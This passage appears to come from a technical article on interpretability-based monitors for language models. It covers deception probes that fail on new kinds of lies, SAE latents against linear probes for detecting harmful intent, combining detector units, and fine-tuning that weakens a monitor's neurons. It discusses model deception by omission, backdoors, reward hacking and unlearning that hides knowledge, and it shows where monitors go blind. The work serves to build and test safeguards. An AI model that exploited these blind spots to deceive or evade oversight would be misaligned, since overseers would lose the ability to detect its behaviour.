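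In the opposite direction, a probe trained on expectation-inverted lies had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five basic types. AUROC is the probability that a probe gives a random lie a higher score than a random truth, so 0.5 is chance. At 0.28, the probe scores the truth higher in about 72% of pairs. This resembles the exchanged layout in the two-context example, where a decoder trained in the first context was always wrong in the second. Reversing the probe's sign would raise its AUROC to about 0.72, but a researcher would need labelled examples of the new kind of lie to know that the sign should be reversed.

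A probe trained on all the types of lie did well on each of them. So at least one direction separates every kind of lie in that study from honest statements, but a probe trained on a single kind may not find it, and we don't know how well the joint probe would work on kinds outside the study. Sycophancy transferred better in base models than in chat models, so chat training had apparently made the models represent sycophantic lies less like the others.

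*Rift* and *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* mostly concern truth and falsehood, which isn't the same as deception. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) points out that many "deception probes" are in effect trained as lie detectors. One of the eight earlier probes it examines learned from simple statements about cities and translations from Spanish. Tests using characters who deny well-known facts exposed failures on role-play. A model that plays a flat-earther at the user's request says false things but deceives nobody. A probe for falsehood might be right to fire in this case but would still be a bad monitor for deception.

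Models can also deceive by leaving things out, without saying anything false. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) compares fabrication with omission, and instructed deception with spontaneous deception. The second comparison follows a 2025 study in which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained probes on models instructed to be honest or deceptive, then tested them in scenarios such as insider trading, where the model deceived without being told to. *Asymmetries* also steered models and found that success at detecting deception and success at controlling it do not always go together. Steering results like those for the toxic persona latent therefore can't replace testing a unit as a detector.

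*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) recommends giving up on a universal deception detector. Across 2,000 probes, the design of the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) explained 70.6% of the differences in performance. The best single probe improved AUROC by only 0.032 over the baseline, while matching a probe to each type of deception improved it by up to 0.108. The 0.108 figure is optimistic because it comes from choosing probes after seeing the results. On synthetic data, however, targeted probes often beat the baseline even when they were chosen in advance.

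When a probe fails to transfer, the activations may not contain the distinction, or the probe may be reading the wrong direction. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) checks which by training a fresh probe on half of each test set and evaluating it on the other half. If the fresh probe succeeds where the old one failed, the activations do contain the distinction, and the developer can add examples of that kind of lie to the training data or use a separate probe.

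### Latents, probes and neurons as detectors

If latents corresponded to the concepts a network uses, we might expect them to make better monitors than probes, which can learn any accidental pattern in their training data. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this on prompts with harmful intent. They trained detectors for Gemma 2 9B on harmful and harmless requests, some with jailbreaks added. The final test used other datasets, new jailbreaks, and harmless requests that look harmful, such as one to repeat an alarming sentence in capital letters.

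| Detector | Training data | New datasets and jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the activations | Perfect | AUROC of about 0.999 |
| One SAE latent | Poor fit | Usually well below the probe |
| About 20 SAE latents | Good fit | Clearly worse than the probe |

Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. Part of the problem was that the SAEs lost information. Compared with a probe on the original activations, a probe on the SAE's reconstructions did only 0.0009 worse on the training data but 0.048 worse on the new data.

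Smith and colleagues don't know why the latents did so badly. The SAEs may have failed to learn a concept of harmful intent that the model has, or the model may have no such concept and the probe may combine many weaker clues. If the second explanation is right, the best detector for harmful intent isn't a shared abstraction, and looking for a single unit would have been a mistake.

Even a near-perfect AUROC does not show that a monitor will work when harm is rare. The final test had 3,850 prompts. If all of them had been harmless and none had raised an alarm, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.08%, or nearly 800 false alarms per million harmless messages. To find out whether a monitor is usable on real traffic, a developer needs to run it on a very large sample of that traffic.

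*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni et al., 2025) compared SAE probes with ordinary probes on many datasets, concentrating on difficult conditions. SAE probes sometimes did better on individual datasets, but adding them to a combination of other methods didn't consistently improve results. According to Smith and colleagues, SAE probes had an advantage only when many of the labels were wrong, or possibly when there was little data.

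Better reconstruction doesn't necessarily fix this. In a follow-up post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the same team warns that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to how useful an SAE is in practice. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, three of four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance in synthetic data but recovered only 7–9% of the true features.

One practical advantage of latents is that people can inspect them. Smith and colleagues looked at the latents that best separated their harmful and harmless prompts, and found one that seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions. They corrected this imbalance before training the final probes, which would otherwise probably have learned the same shortcut. But Kantamneni and colleagues could find such errors without an SAE, for example by reading the passages that a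 linear probe scored highest.

Probes need labelled examples, which may not exist for a new kind of harm. Shone and Dunlap tried choosing MLP neurons without labels instead. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search picked neurons using their top-activating passages, automated descriptions and J-lens readouts, which show the tokens each neuron promotes. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

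Neurons are a sensible starting point when nobody has collected examples yet, but a probe is usually better once someone has. Barez and colleagues note that the J-lens works only in a certain range of layers and mainly on single tokens. A harm with no characteristic words, such as gradually isolating someone from their friends, would therefore be hard to find in a list of tokens. The studies use different models and tests, so they don't show whether neurons are better detectors than SAE latents.

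### Testing and combining units

Both worked examples suggest tests that a developer can run before relying on a unit. To look for absorption, the developer should list the subtypes of the harm, leave some of them out when choosing the unit and its threshold, and report recall for each subtype. The deception results suggest leaving out whole formats as well, since new subjects in an old template may not reveal much. A probe can help find the cases the unit misses, as it did for words starting with S.

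To estimate false alarms, the developer should list everything else that activates the unit and how often each occurs in real use. If 0.1% of messages are about dentistry and these always set off the alarm, we should expect 1,000 false alarms per million messages. The same unit might cause almost none in a coding assistant, where dentistry seldom comes up.

Combining units can help a lot, depending on why they share concepts. Suppose a second unit also fires on 9 of the 10 scams and on 1,000 harmless messages. In the "unrelated topics" column, the first unit's other topic is dentistry, the second unit's is gardening, and the two topics occur independently. In the "harmless deception" column, both units represent deception and fire on the same harmless messages. We calculate the expected number of scams caught by assuming that the two units miss scams independently.

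| Alarm when | Scams caught | False alarms: unrelated topics | False alarms: harmless deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first unit fires | 9 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Both units fire | 8.1 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Either unit fires | 9.9 | 1,999 | 1,000 |

Requiring both units to fire raises precision from 0.9% to 89% when the topics are unrelated, and loses only about one scam. The same requirement removes no false alarms when both units are for deception. Their misses would probably coincide too, so raising an alarm when either unit fires would catch few extra scams. If adding a second, similar unit doesn't reduce false alarms, that is some evidence that the two units represent the same property. In that case the developer should add a different kind of signal, such as a unit for fiction.

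### Rechecking after fine-tuning

Developers often fine-tune a model after someone has built a monitor for it. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in models fine-tuned to have flaws with the same neuron in the original model. The flaws included emergent misalignment, backdoors (behaviour that a particular trigger sets off) and subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated output. Shone and Dunlap concluded that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons learned in pre-training. They could also use neurons to find the hidden behaviour from the weights.

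A description of a neuron in the original model may still be accurate after further training, which is encouraging for monitoring. But how strongly the neuron activates can change even if its meaning doesn't. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) used probes to find neurons that distinguished harmful from benign requests in five language models for code. After 600 steps of training on harmful data, the same neurons were much less active and the models complied with more harmful requests. If a neuron's activation on such requests falls from 8 to 5, an alarm with a threshold of 6 no longer triggers.

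A fall in activation is also ambiguous, because the model may be receiving fewer harmful requests or may no longer represent them in the same way. To tell the two apart, a developer can run a fixed set of harmful and harmless examples through the model after every round of fine-tuning, even a short one. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, 35 steps of training on secure code reversed nearly all of the misalignment that insecure code had caused.

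Developers should also be careful about retiring a monitor after unlearning, which is training meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge. Shone and Dunlap examined public models trained to unlearn cybersecurity knowledge and found that most methods seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A model that answers test questions poorly may therefore still have the knowledge the monitor was meant to detect.

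### When the question can stay open

A monitor can be useful even if nobody knows whether its units represent shared abstractions. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. The probes detect an internal signal that accompanies the cheating, and Goodfire reports that they work in real time. A company can use such a probe if it reliably separates cheating from honest work on the tasks the company runs, even without knowing whether the signal represents cheating itself, awareness of the grader or a mixture of several things.

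The consequences of an alarm matter too. In the scam example, more than 99% of alarms were false, but a second model or a person would have to check only 1,009 messages instead of a million, and would find 9 of the 10 scams. That may be worthwhile if checking takes little effort and harmless users notice nothing, but it would be unacceptable if every alarm suspended someone's account.

A developer needs to know what a unit represents when relying on it for cases that nobody has tested. Suppose a company wants to give an agent access to its payment system because a deception unit stayed inactive during a month of trials. If the trials included only false statements, the unit's inactivity is little evidence about whether the agent would leave a suspicious transfer out of its report. The company would need evidence that the model represents lies and omissions in the same way, and that the unit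 responds to both.
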